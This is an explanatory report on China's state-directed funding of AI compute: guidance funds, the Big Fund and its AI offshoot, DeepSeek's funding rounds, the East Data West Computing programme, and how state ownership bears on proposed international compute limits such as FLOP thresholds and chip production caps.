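# China's state-directed compute investment and its bearing on negotiable limits

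## What is being financed and what could be limited

China's state-directed compute investment is the spending by Chinese governments, state-backed funds and state-owned firms on the chips and data centres that train and run artificial intelligence (AI). Public money pays for a large share of the country's AI computing capacity, though analysts dispute how large. The spending matters to diplomacy because several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements that would slow AI by limiting computing, and such an agreement would achieve little without China. A government that owns or has funded data centres stands to lose something if a treaty restricts their use, but it may also find the restriction easier to carry out. There is no public record of Beijing accepting or refusing a compute limit on financial grounds, so any link between the spending and the diplomacy is an inference.

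### Compute, chips and data centres

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, uses "compute" to mean both the hardware that AI systems need and the amount of calculation that goes into training one. Researchers measure the calculation used to train a model as a total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. They measure what hardware can do, whether in one data centre or a whole country, in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The usual unit for large installations is the EFLOPS, which is 10^18 operations per second.

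The common yardstick for hardware is the H100, an AI chip from the US company Nvidia. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) rates it at 989 trillion operations a second, so roughly 1,010 of them make one EFLOPS. This rating assumes 16-bit numbers. The chip runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so an EFLOPS figure without its number format can mislead by a factor of two or more.

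The total computation that chips perform is their rated speed multiplied by the running time and by the fraction of that speed they achieve in practice. One EFLOPS of chips working at half speed would need about 23 days to perform 10^24 FLOP, and more than six years to perform 10^26. With 25 EFLOPS, 10^26 FLOP would take about three months. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, took about 3×10^24 FLOP. The first model above 10^26 FLOP in the records of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, was Grok-3, from the US company xAI, in February 2025. Epoch projected from the trend that there would be around 30 such models by the start of 2027.

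Training sets a model's parameters, the numerical weights that determine how it responds. It begins with pre-training on very large datasets and continues with post-training, which adapts the model to particular tasks or behaviour. Inference is running the finished model to answer questions or do work, and it continues for as long as anyone uses the model. The same chips can often do both jobs, which makes it hard to restrict training without also restricting inference. One remedy that Scher and colleagues describe is to limit the bandwidth between chips, because training with 2025 algorithms needs far more of it than inference does. A data centre with slow cables between its chips could serve existing models but not train large new ones.

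The physical plant includes more than chips. *GPU infrastructure* (2026), a financing briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, lists data centres, accelerators, the software that allocates work among them, network connections, power and cooling. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW) around the clock and needs cooling equipment large enough to show up in satellite images, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). A hundred H100s, by contrast, fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

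Scher and colleagues give AI chips a life cycle of "only a few years", whereas a data centre's building, substation and grid connection can serve for decades. An owner who keeps a site in use must therefore replace its chips several times. Clifford Chance's briefing *Data Centres & AI Compute Infrastructure Insights 2026* (2026) describes capital moving from real estate into processors and servers, whose rapid refresh cycles worry lenders. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that companies and governments worldwide will spend almost $1 trillion on data centres in 2026.

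### Who decides in China

The Chinese Communist Party sets the direction of policy. Final authority rests with its top leadership, the Politburo Standing Committee under Xi Jinping, and the State Council, China's cabinet, runs the government beneath it. Several bodies below the State Council share responsibility for compute:

- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the central economic planning body. It drafts national plans and reviews major investment projects.
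- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) regulates telecommunications and oversees the electronics industry, chips included.
- The National Data Administration, which dates from 2023 and sits under the NDRC, coordinates data policy and much of the planning for computing infrastructure.
- The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) exercises the central government's rights as owner of its largest non-financial firms, among them the three state telecom operators.

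Provinces and cities influence what gets built as much as any ministry does. They have their own budgets, land and investment funds, and they compete for projects. The foreign ministry leads arms-control diplomacy rather than any of the economic agencies, so the officials who would negotiate a compute limit are mostly not the ones who plan or own the assets.

A five-year plan sets out the leadership's priorities, and some numerical targets, for the economy and society. Ministries, provinces and state firms then draw up matching plans. The current plan, the 15th, runs to 2030. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, compared with six in the previous one. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute notes provisions for computing clusters at national hubs, government purchases of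 computing services and exploring "ultra-large" clusters.

Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in the same collection, explains that local governments had raced to build data centres, often with little regard for demand or the capacity of the local grid. She reads the plan's instruction to "coordinate the layout and orderly construction of computing infrastructure" as a reassertion of central authority over where capacity goes. This is some evidence that Beijing wants control over construction, but weaker evidence that it has that control, since Triolo regards five-year plans as high-level guidance these days, flexible about how anyone reaches the goals. The instruction also does not set a ceiling, and Schaefer describes a government trying to get more output from scarce hardware.

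### Four kinds of limit

Proposals for international agreements on AI tend to focus on compute because inspectors can measure it, whereas an algorithm can be carried on a memory stick. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that only a few companies have much compute.

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, compared eight sets of proposals and found numerical thresholds in four. One of the four is a full draft treaty led by the United States and China, written by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, is a plan to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that an international agency agree on computation limits, which would then take legal force in the signatory countries. The fourth is a 2025 proposal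 by Al Ramiah and colleagues for a "pause button".

| Proposal | Training banned above | Training regulated above | Hardware speed banned above | Hardware regulated above | Chip production caps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | none | 16 H100-equivalents | yes |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none | none | none | yes |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s | no |
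| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s | no |

A training threshold, the most developed of the four kinds of limit, caps the FLOP that anyone may use to train a single model. The proposed caps differ by a factor of a thousand. A cap of 10^24 would have made DeepSeek-V3 illegal to train, while a cap of 10^27 would have allowed every model known in early 2025, though the larger ones would have needed a licence. In the MIRI draft, training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues for counting FLOP on the grounds that the figure tracks capability reasonably well and that a developer can estimate it before training starts.

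A fixed FLOP limit becomes less effective over time because better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given capability, by about a factor of three each year on the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. After four years, a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what about 8×10^25 does today. They would therefore restrict research too, while *Keep the Future Human* would let the agency lower the limit over time. Inference on existing models would stay legal under the MIRI draft and the similar regime in *The Closing Window* (2026). Both add that controls on training will no longer be enough if models appear that are dangerous merely to run.

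A cap on total capacity would limit how many EFLOPS a country may operate, whatever it uses them for. None of the thresholds in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison is identified as a national total. The closest are the speed limits in the table, which make sense only for a single facility or cluster, because 10^19 FLOP/s (10 EFLOPS) is about 10,000 H100s, which one 10 MW site could hold. Other provisions govern where chips are located but don't limit how many there are. The MIRI draft would give governments 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) into declared and monitored facilities.

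Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, relies on a similar inventory. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) summarises the plan as a deal between the United States and China in 2029, a pause in frontier development in 2035 and a resumption in 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, at least 98.5% of China's chips would be where American auditors could check them. China would have matching access on the American side. Two governments with that sort of inventory could negotiate a capacity cap fairly easily, at least technically.

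The clearest text for a halt to new construction is a domestic American bill, the AI Data Center Moratorium Act. Introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, it would stop new AI data centres until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. It covers facilities above 20 MW, according to *Ocasio-Cortez, Sanders unveil AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Oladimeji, 2026). That is enough power for about 20,000 H100s. The clause quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* applies to the "construction or upgrading of all new AI data center projects". How broadly a court read "upgrading" would matter a good deal, because owners often replace chips. The bill would also ban exports of AI computing infrastructure to countries without equivalent safety and environmental laws, according to the Office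 of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The ban would put pressure on other governments to pass similar laws, but it falls well short of a negotiated halt.

A limit on chip production would act earliest in the chain. Article VI of the MIRI draft would allow its governing council, initially the United States and China, to cap the number of AI chips made each year, but it gives no figure. The stated aim is to permit the replacement of ageing chips and "modest expansion for approved applications", while preventing a stockpile that would let a country leave the agreement and race ahead. Any factory that inspectors could not track would have to stop making AI chips.

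A production limit that lasts long enough also limits total capacity, because chips wear out or become obsolete. If chips serve for four years and a country is allowed to add 100 EFLOPS of new ones annually, its working stock will settle at about 400 EFLOPS, whatever it was at the start. Imports and owners who keep old chips running complicate this calculation.

### Two expectations about public money

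The technical literature on these limits mostly leaves ownership aside. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions, but grant that these may bind before the technical limits do. China's public investment is one such friction, or possibly has the opposite effect.

China's state-directed compute investment could give Beijing a reason to refuse limits. State firms, local governments and public funds have paid for data centres and chip factories, and they count on future revenue to justify the expense and service the debt. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets. In China, the state would bear a substantial part of those costs. If this reasoning is right, Chinese resistance should be strongest to limits that would idle publicly funded assets, and it should increase as the build-out grows.

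The rival expectation is that state ownership makes limits easier to accept and carry out. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government might have to use eminent domain to bring chips into monitored sites, and compensate their private owners. Beijing could instruct a company it already controls and spread the loss across the public accounts. On this view, the central government would close or redirect publicly funded capacity when it had reason to, and local governments would go along with it.

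Both expectations could be partly right, because a state's willingness to sign an agreement is separate from its ability to enforce it. A state with the power to shut down its own data centres may still prefer to keep them running.

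## Government guidance funds and the state's shares in chipmakers and AI labs

Some of the public money behind Chinese compute buys shares in chipmakers and AI labs instead of paying for data centres directly. These companies build or rent computing capacity themselves. The money usually comes through a government guidance fund, in which a public sponsor puts up part of the capital to attract the rest for industries it wants to develop. According to the PitchBook figures in Lazarus's *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (2026), government-linked investors took part in fewer than 10 Chinese AI deals a year before 2018 and in more than 140 in 2025.

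### From public budget to company shares

*Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses several hundred Chinese documents to describe how these funds work. A ministry, province or city creates the fund, sets a target size and commits money from its budget. It then looks for other investors, whose contributions Chinese officials call "social capital". Most funds aim to raise 70–80% of their money this way. The fund is usually a limited partnership, in which a general partner chooses the investments and the limited partners supply capital and share the gains or losses. The general partner may be an institution founded by the government, a state investment company or an outside professional manager.

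Much of the "social capital" is public money too, because state-owned firms and state banks are frequent limited partners. In four Shandong funds that provincial auditors examined in 2018, the government and provincial state firms had supplied 80.52% of the capital. A former senior official quoted by Luong and colleagues says state firms like these funds because their managers can say they were following government policy if a guidance fund loses money, but would have to answer for a loss in a private fund. In June 2026, Beijing's municipal government launched a 22 billion yuan fund founded by nine city-owned firms and one urban district, according to 姚 (2026), in *一周产业基金｜北京百亿级国资基金落地；多地布局AI产业基金*.

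A guidance fund can buy shares in companies directly or through sub-funds it invests in. It expects to sell the shares eventually, either on the stock market after a listing or to another buyer. A buy-back clause gives it another way to exit by obliging the company or its founder to repurchase the shares if the company misses an agreed goal, such as listing by a certain date. This makes the investment resemble a loan.

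There is little evidence on such terms. Luong and colleagues cite researchers who found that some guidance funds made "debt disguised as equity" investments. They also quote the head of a Hangzhou food company, who said that a peer had only two years to repay a local fund. Neither example involves an AI company, so it is unclear how common these terms are in AI.

### Leverage on paper and in practice

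The NDRC and the finance ministry launched a national venture capital guidance fund on 26 December 2025. According to Zhu (2025), in *China Launches CNY1 Trillion Venture Capital Guidance Fund to Back Hard Technology*, it has 100 billion yuan ($14.3 billion) of government capital and a target of 1 trillion yuan for the whole structure. The intended leverage is the target divided by the government's contribution:

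1,000 billion ÷ 100 billion = 10

Each yuan of central money is therefore supposed to attract nine more, which the fund can raise in two steps. A central company invests in three regional funds, for the Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong–Hong Kong areas, which then invest in sub-funds that buy the shares. If outside investors increase the money about 3.2 times at each step, the total grows tenfold. An ordinary guidance fund that gets 70–80% of its capital from others has a leverage of 3.3 to 5, so the plan is not unrealistic. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026) reports that three Shanghai funds of funds announced 4.71 billion yuan in January 2026 for 17 sub-funds with a combined size of 22.89 billion, a leverage of 4.9. Six of the 17 specialise in AI and four in chips.

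By early 2020 China had 1,741 guidance funds with a combined target of 11 trillion yuan, but they had raised only 4.76 trillion, or 43%. A national fund that raised the same share of its target would end up with about 430 billion yuan and a leverage of 4.3.

The tenfold figure also counts public money from other sources. Xinhua's *China unveils national venture capital guidance fund to boost innovation* (2025) lists local governments and central state-owned enterprises among the intended contributors. If the public share were as high as in the four Shandong funds, the state would supply about 805 billion of the trillion yuan, and each public yuan would attract only 24 fen of private money. Four funds in one province are too few to support a forecast, but they show how much the two measures of leverage can differ.

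Money that a fund has raised may also sit idle. When the National Audit Office spot-checked provincial venture capital guidance funds in 2018, one in six had never made an outside investment. Luong and colleagues attribute this to inexperienced managers, cautious sponsors and a shortage of suitable companies. Many regions had created AI funds although they had few AI firms, and local rules often required a fund to spend half its money in its own region. Shandong's auditors found nearly 2 billion yuan of fund money in entrusted loans, asset management products and similar holdings. These findings predate the current AI boom, which has presumably made suitable companies easier to find.

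The national fund tries to avoid some of these faults. It has no geographic requirement for its investments. It began with 49 sub-funds and 27 projects, and officials expect it to have more than 600 sub-funds eventually. At least 70% of its capital must go to seed-stage and early-stage companies, whereas in 2018 only about a quarter of guidance fund investments went to companies at the seed or start-up stage.

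The fund will invest for ten years, until about 2035, and then sell its shares over the next ten, until about 2045. Plan A schedules a pause in frontier development for 2035, about when the selling would begin. A fall in share prices then might worry the fund's sponsors less than it would a private investor, because the finance ministry has said it will judge the fund on policy outcomes and compliance rather than short-term profit and loss.

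### Why local governments turned to funds

Local governments adopted guidance funds partly because the central government had restricted their subsidies. Cheng, Xu and Yang (2026), in *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China*, study the amended Budget Law, which took effect in January 2015. The law required governments to put all revenue and spending on budget and limited what local governments could borrow for. A State Council notice of December 2014 also stopped them from setting their own subsidy rates. But local officials still needed economic growth to win promotion, and buying shares was a permitted way to support industry. Wuhan's government wrote in 2015 that industrial money should go into equity investments rather than subsidies.

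To test this explanation, Cheng and colleagues combined a commercial database with business registrations and the official register of investment funds. They classed 107,109 of the resulting 415,662 venture investments, about 26%, as government investments. They then compared cities by how heavily they had subsidised firms before the reform, since the heavy subsidisers had the most to lose. Each additional percentage point in the earlier subsidy rate led to a 0.4% rise in government venture investment after 2014. Private venture investment also increased. Cities that had subsidised more heavily had fewer new firms, but those firms had more capital.

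The comparison gives good reason to think the reform pushed cities towards funds, because the cities showed no sign of diverging beforehand once other differences were controlled for. It can't establish how much of the national boom the reform caused, since it measures only differences between cities. Luong and colleagues also attribute the boom of 2015 to 2018 to central promotion of the funds and imitation among local officials. If a local fund partly replaces a subsidy, its sponsor may care about local growth at least as much as the value of the shares.

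By 2025 the central government was trying to correct problems with how the funds were run. The *Guiding Opinions of the General Office of the State Council* (2025) apply to funds that governments at every level establish through their budgets. CSET's introduction to its translation lists the problems the policy addresses: local governments using funds to poach companies and talent from their neighbours, incompetent or overly cautious managers, and bureaucratic interference in investment decisions. Local governments have continued to set up funds since the rules were issued. In the same week of June 2026 as Beijing's 22 billion yuan fund, 姚 reported new AI funds in Wuhan and Xiamen and a 5 billion yuan manufacturing fund in Changsha.

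### How much went to AI

*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of where the money has gone. Government funds are hard to follow because 73% of their money passes through other funds on its way to companies. The researchers traced it through up to four layers of ownership and linked more than 90% of the investments to specific firms. Their data cover 1,863 government funds, 6,514 intermediate funds and 45,419 companies. The government funds invested $912 billion in the decade to mid-2023, of which 23% went to AI firms.

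That share comes to about $210 billion, or $21 billion a year. By PitchBook's count, all Chinese AI venture deals, public and private, totalled $23.3 billion in the peak year of 2021 and have been worth $10–11 billion a year since 2024. Government funds can hardly have matched the whole market in an average year, so the two sources must define an AI firm differently. Beraja and colleagues identified 1.4 million Chinese AI firms from business registrations. Many presumably use AI in some ordinary business and own little compute. The $210 billion is best read as an upper estimate of public venture money for AI, and it is of very little use for estimating investment in data centres.

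*Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, reports that government funds are more evenly spread across the country than private ones and play a larger part in poorer inland regions. Government funds tend to choose AI firms that have produced less software. Those firms then increase their output faster than privately backed firms, but from a lower base, and they did not overtake them in total output. SCCEI adds that it remains unclear whether the innovation justifies the sums invested.

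Cheng and colleagues find that government funds prefer mature ventures with more registered capital. This seems to conflict with the claim that the funds back weaker firms. Both can be true, because a company may have plenty of capital but little software.

Of the 4,115 AI firms with both government and private investors, 71% received government investment first. Private investors were much more likely to follow when a government fund had bought shares directly than when its money had arrived through another fund, which suggests that they were not just spotting the same promising companies later. Beraja and colleagues conclude that private investors respond more to the government's choice of company than to the money itself. If they are right, a small government stake can attract a lot of private capital.

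### The Big Fund and the National AI Industry Investment Fund

The state makes its largest investments in hardware through the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, generally known as the Big Fund. The fund dates from 2014 and has held shares in SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, and in the memory maker YMTC. The finance ministry supplied 25.95% of the capital for its first phase, and an arm of the state-owned China Development Bank supplied 23.07%. Other shareholders included the national tobacco company, a Beijing city investment firm and China Mobile. According to a 2018 analysis that Luong and colleagues quote, no private investor took part, so the first phase reached almost four times the ministry's own contribution using only state money.

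The third phase began in May 2024 and has a registered capital of 344 billion yuan, according to the South China Morning Post's *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* (2025). The chipmakers it backs also benefit from rules that favour domestic chips.

The Big Fund gained an AI offshoot in early 2025. Ma and Tan (2025), in *China sets up 60b yuan national AI fund to accelerate tech innovation*, report that MIIT and the finance ministry established the National AI Industry Investment Fund to invest in AI infrastructure and technology. It has 60.06 billion yuan and a 13-year horizon, and covers computing power, algorithms, data and applications. zhangxinyue (2025) reported for the business site TMTPost that the Big Fund's third phase is the only limited partner and supplied 60 billion yuan of the total. The AI fund has therefore attracted almost no outside capital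 at its own level, and adding its 60 billion yuan to the Big Fund's 344 billion counts the same money twice.

Little is public about what the AI fund has bought. An MIIT official said at a press conference in October 2026 that the fund had invested in a batch of projects, according to 财新网's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026). 战投观察's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026) points out that he did not name the companies or the sums. Some of the fund's purchases appear in company registrations. In November it became a shareholder of Shiyuan Technology in Shenzhen, according to 天天在线新财经's *国家人工智能产业基金等入股识渊科技* (2026). The fund's best-known holding is in DeepSeek.

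### DeepSeek's first outside investors

DeepSeek had no outside shareholders until 2026. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had financed it from his hedge fund business. When he began looking for investors in April, press reports put the company's value at $10 billion. Within a month they put it at $45–50 billion and named the Big Fund as the lead investor.

DeepSeek's funding round closed in June with more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). Its founder, Liang, led the round with about 20 billion yuan of his own money, according to *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). The rumour that the Big Fund would lead was wrong, but the Big Fund was involved indirectly, since the AI fund took part and its money comes from the Big Fund.

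The Information, a technology news site, reported the deal's unusual terms, citing two people with direct knowledge of them. Outside investors had to put their money into a limited partnership that Liang manages, with no votes in DeepSeek and a five-year ban on selling. The only exception was the National AI Industry Investment Fund, which paid 1 billion yuan for shares in DeepSeek itself, with votes and no ban on selling, according to the Chinese account of the report in 金融界's *中国AI行业最大单轮融资* (2026).

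Company records from July confirm part of this. They show two new shareholders, the partnership with 8.52% and the AI fund with about 0.28%, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). The claims about voting rights and the freedom to sell still depend on The Information's sources.

The reported sums are roughly consistent. If 1 billion yuan bought 0.28%, DeepSeek was worth about 357 billion yuan, which is between the 400 billion that Jiang's source gave and the 320–350 billion that 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026) calculated from listed companies' disclosures. At that valuation, the partnership's stake would have cost about 30 billion. Adding Liang's 20 billion and the state AI fund's 1 billion gives a total of 51 billion, of which the state fund supplied about 2%. The internet company Tencent, which holds more than a third of the partnership, has an economic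 interest in DeepSeek about ten times the state fund's, but no vote.

A second round followed after a pause. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that in July DeepSeek told some prospective investors it was suspending the deal, partly because Liang was annoyed that his remarks to investors were circulating online. By November a second partnership held 17.3% of the company. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) puts DeepSeek's value after this round at about 615.5 billion yuan and cites earlier reports that the round raised about 105.5 billion yuan.

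State firms were much more prominent this time. An investment arm of the state telecom operator China Mobile supplied 7.65% of the partnership's money, and China Telecom, also a state operator, supplied 2.87%, according to 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*. Together with an arm of CITIC Securities, part of a state-owned group, and a fund linked to the state insurer China Life, they account for about 23% of the partnership, which corresponds to about 4% of DeepSeek and 24 billion yuan.

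| Investor | Round | How it invested | Interest in DeepSeek after that round | Who votes the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | June | directly | 0.28% | the fund |
| Tencent | June | first partnership | about 2.8% | Liang |
| Battery maker CATL and an affiliate | June | first partnership | about 1.4% | Liang |
| China Mobile | autumn | second partnership | about 1.3% | Liang |
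| China Telecom | autumn | second partnership | about 0.5% | Liang |

DeepSeek's first funding round was mainly meant to pay for model development and more computing resources, according to 证券时报, and Fan and Li also mention plans for more capacity. Public investors are therefore helping to pay for DeepSeek's future compute, although they will not own the chips.

### What the shares give the state

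The state's shares in AI labs mainly give it a claim on future growth. If the AI fund has neither bought nor sold since June, its 1 billion yuan stake was worth about 1.4 billion yuan at the November valuation. The fund may also be able to sell early, since DeepSeek has hired CITIC Securities to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market. First-round investors in the partnerships cannot sell for five years.

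The shares seem to give the fund little influence. With 0.28% of the vote, it cannot outvote a founder who controls most of the company, and none of the reported terms gives it a veto. Its direct holding may be more useful for getting information, because Chinese company law lets shareholders of a limited company ask to inspect its accounts. 杨 reports that other investors received little material about DeepSeek, and that those who asked for better terms were generally unable to negotiate. One state-owned investor stayed out of the second round because it was unwilling to enter the partnership structure. Liang is an extreme case, since far more investors wanted shares than he had to sell. But he is probably not alone in wanting to limit the involvement of state-linked investors. Cheng and colleagues cite a field experiment in which Chinese firms often resisted such investors for fear of interference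 in management.

Beijing can also direct these companies through its regulatory authority, which does not depend on owning shares. For example, in April 2026 the NDRC told Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, not to accept American capital without government clearance, as Lazarus reports.

Public funds probably have more influence over which companies get money in the first place. A 2019 survey by the research firm Zero2IPO found that in 29% of guidance funds, government finance or state-asset departments had final approval over investments, and in 25% they had seats on the investment committee. In chipmaking, where the Big Fund's third phase alone has 344 billion yuan, the state has a large claim on the industry's growth and can influence which factories expand. Western governments have also begun to take equity stakes in chip companies.

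A cap on chip production would hit the Big Fund's investments most directly, while a low training threshold would do more damage to DeepSeek's value. A shareholder normally can't lose more than it paid for its shares, but some guidance fund sponsors would, because they have promised to cover other investors' losses.

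## East Data West Computing and the national computing network

Besides buying shares in chipmakers and AI labs, the central government tries to influence where data centres go and how they work together. East Data West Computing steers construction to eight regions, several of them in the poorer interior. The national computing network would link the country's data centres, so that a customer in Shanghai could use spare capacity in Inner Mongolia.

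### The design of the programme

The model for East Data West Computing was Guizhou, a poor south-western province with a cool climate and plenty of hydropower. *Energy and AI Coordination in the 'Eastern Data Western Computing' Plan* (Stokols, 2025) traces the policy to a development zone there, the Gui'an New Area, which a provincial leader proposed in 2011. The zone attracted data centres from Tencent, Huawei, Apple and all three state telecom operators. In May 2021 the NDRC and three other central agencies issued a similar national plan, and the programme began in early 2022.

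The plan designates eight "national hub nodes" containing ten data-centre clusters. Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia are the remote hubs. A fifth covers Chengdu and Chongqing, the two biggest cities in western China. The other three are the Beijing–Tianjin–Hebei region, the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai, and the Guangdong–Hong Kong–Macau area. Even in these three, the plan puts clusters in outlying places such as Zhangjiakou, north-west of Beijing.

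The economic case was mainly about energy. In 2022 the east had 80% of China's compute while the west had 70% of its renewable energy, according to *"Eastern Data, Western Compute" is Fake* (2026), by Irene and Nick in the newsletter ChinaTalk. Land is also cheaper in the west, and cold air can do much of the cooling. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) puts the price of green electricity in Inner Mongolia at about 0.35 yuan (5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour. Operators there can rely on natural cooling for nearly ten months of the year.

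How much distance from a data centre matters depends on the job. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a data centre 1,000 km away adds at least 10 milliseconds to every exchange with its user. A surgeon operating through a remote robot would notice a slow connection. A developer training a model can send the data once and wait weeks for the result, and film rendering can also be queued, as Wang and Wu (2026) explain in *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network*. The 2021 plan gave the four remote hubs work that can wait, such as offline analysis and storage backup. Chatbots are in between, although an extra 20 milliseconds makes little difference to an answer that takes several seconds.

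### Where the capacity went

Irene and Nick argue that the slogan misdescribes what happened. They cite 2025 data from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, in which Hebei, Guangdong and Jiangsu lead the provinces. Guizhou and Inner Mongolia come next, but most of the remaining top ten are also eastern. They think builders have mostly chosen the outskirts of rich eastern cities, much as builders do in other countries.

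Wang and Wu cite official statistics that the eight hubs had more than 80% of the country's AI computing capacity at the end of March 2026. That share includes the three eastern hubs, so it is evidence of concentration in the hubs rather than of a move west.

The ChinaTalk article also questions the savings. The NDRC justified the programme by saying that electricity can make up 70% of a data centre's operating costs, which exclude the building and the chips. ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria estimates that electricity is only about 5% of the total cost of a 400 MW facility over three years. The two figures can both be right if operating costs are only about 7% of the total.

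On these numbers, moving to a region where power costs a third less would cut the total by less than 2%. An operator could lose as much if its chips sat idle for three weeks over three years because nobody nearby could repair the cooling. Skilled staff are scarce in the west. A 2021 industry report found that 87.5% of data-centre workers were in north, east and south China. The NDRC's argument was probably stronger for the data centres of 2021, because ordinary servers cost far less than AI accelerators relative to the power they use.

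A good deal of compute also appears to have gone west. *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (Ma, 2026) maps the main data-centre clusters from public sources and finds the largest in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia. A year earlier, Stokols had thought that Ningxia and Gansu might struggle to attract much investment beyond the state telecom operators. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, has more than 125 EFLOPS, 96% of it for AI, according to Lian (2026). The whole of Jiangsu, a rich eastern province, had 88 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, about 66 of them for AI, according to the provincial government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026).

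That comparison is rough, because both figures are local and given without a number format. Still, if one western city has nearly twice the AI capacity of Jiangsu, Irene and Nick go too far when they describe the western build-out as a handful of data centres for local needs. The capacity seems to have gone to a few favoured western sites and to the edges of the eastern cities.

Another reply is that saving money was never the only purpose. In a comment published by ChinaTalk, one reader argues that "west" in Chinese economic policy often means less-developed regions, wherever they are. By that standard, a data centre in rural Hebei is a success because it eases demand on Beijing's electricity and water. Another reader asks what the poorer regions would have if nobody "wasted" money on them.

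The programme's history supports these comments, though they come only from readers. Stokols links the programme to the Great Western Development campaign of 1999, which was meant to narrow the gap between the interior and the coast. Irene and Nick know of this aim, and their harshest criticism is that the programme encouraged poor provinces to take on debt for data centres that may stand empty.

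Energy planners have since given the programme another purpose. Ma notes that the energy plan of June 2026 treats compute as a source of demand for electricity and calls for connecting data centres directly to clean power. Inner Mongolia, Ningxia and other western regions have wind and solar plants whose output the grid often cannot absorb. Nearby data centres can buy this surplus power, a benefit not included in Zakaria's 5%. Beijing could therefore lose something from a halt to new construction even where the computing earns little.

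### How the network would handle a job

Regions mostly built data centres for themselves, with different standards. *织就算力一张网* (2026), a newspaper feature on the national computing network, calls the result "computing islands". The network is an attempt to connect them, and it works roughly like a booking service.

A data centre first registers its capacity. In 2026 Shanghai's data bureau and communications administration invited suppliers to join the city's platform. Suppliers must connect their systems, report the type and amount of their capacity, and promise stable service, normally for at least a year. Nationally, MIIT's action plan for interconnecting computing power assigns standard identifiers to computing capacity, which national, regional and industry platforms are to collect by 2026. It aims to have standardised connections broadly complete by 2028. The plan applies to "public"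 computing resources, so it probably leaves out capacity a company keeps for its own use.

Xinhua reports that the national service platform lists more than 2,000 computing products from over 200 suppliers and has more than 10,000 business users. It is gradually connecting to platforms in 31 provincial-level regions.

A customer submits a job with its requirements, and the scheduler looks for a centre that fits. Zhang Huawei, who manages China Mobile's scheduling platform, told Wang and Wu that urgency, budget and the chips needed should determine where a job runs. The data travels to the centre over a fast line, and the results come back the same way. A centre in Zhengzhou, in central China, already takes work from Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. An executive of Sugon, the computer maker involved, says that moving jobs between centres and away from busy periods raised use of the network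 there from under 50% to full load. This is a supplier's own claim, given without a time period or method.

Small local centres can join too. A centre that the government of Xiamen's Siming district developed with China Mobile became a node of the national network in 2026, according to the Fujian provincial government (2026). It has about 2.2 EFLOPS, including capacity brought in from elsewhere, out of a public total of about 2.7 EFLOPS for the city.

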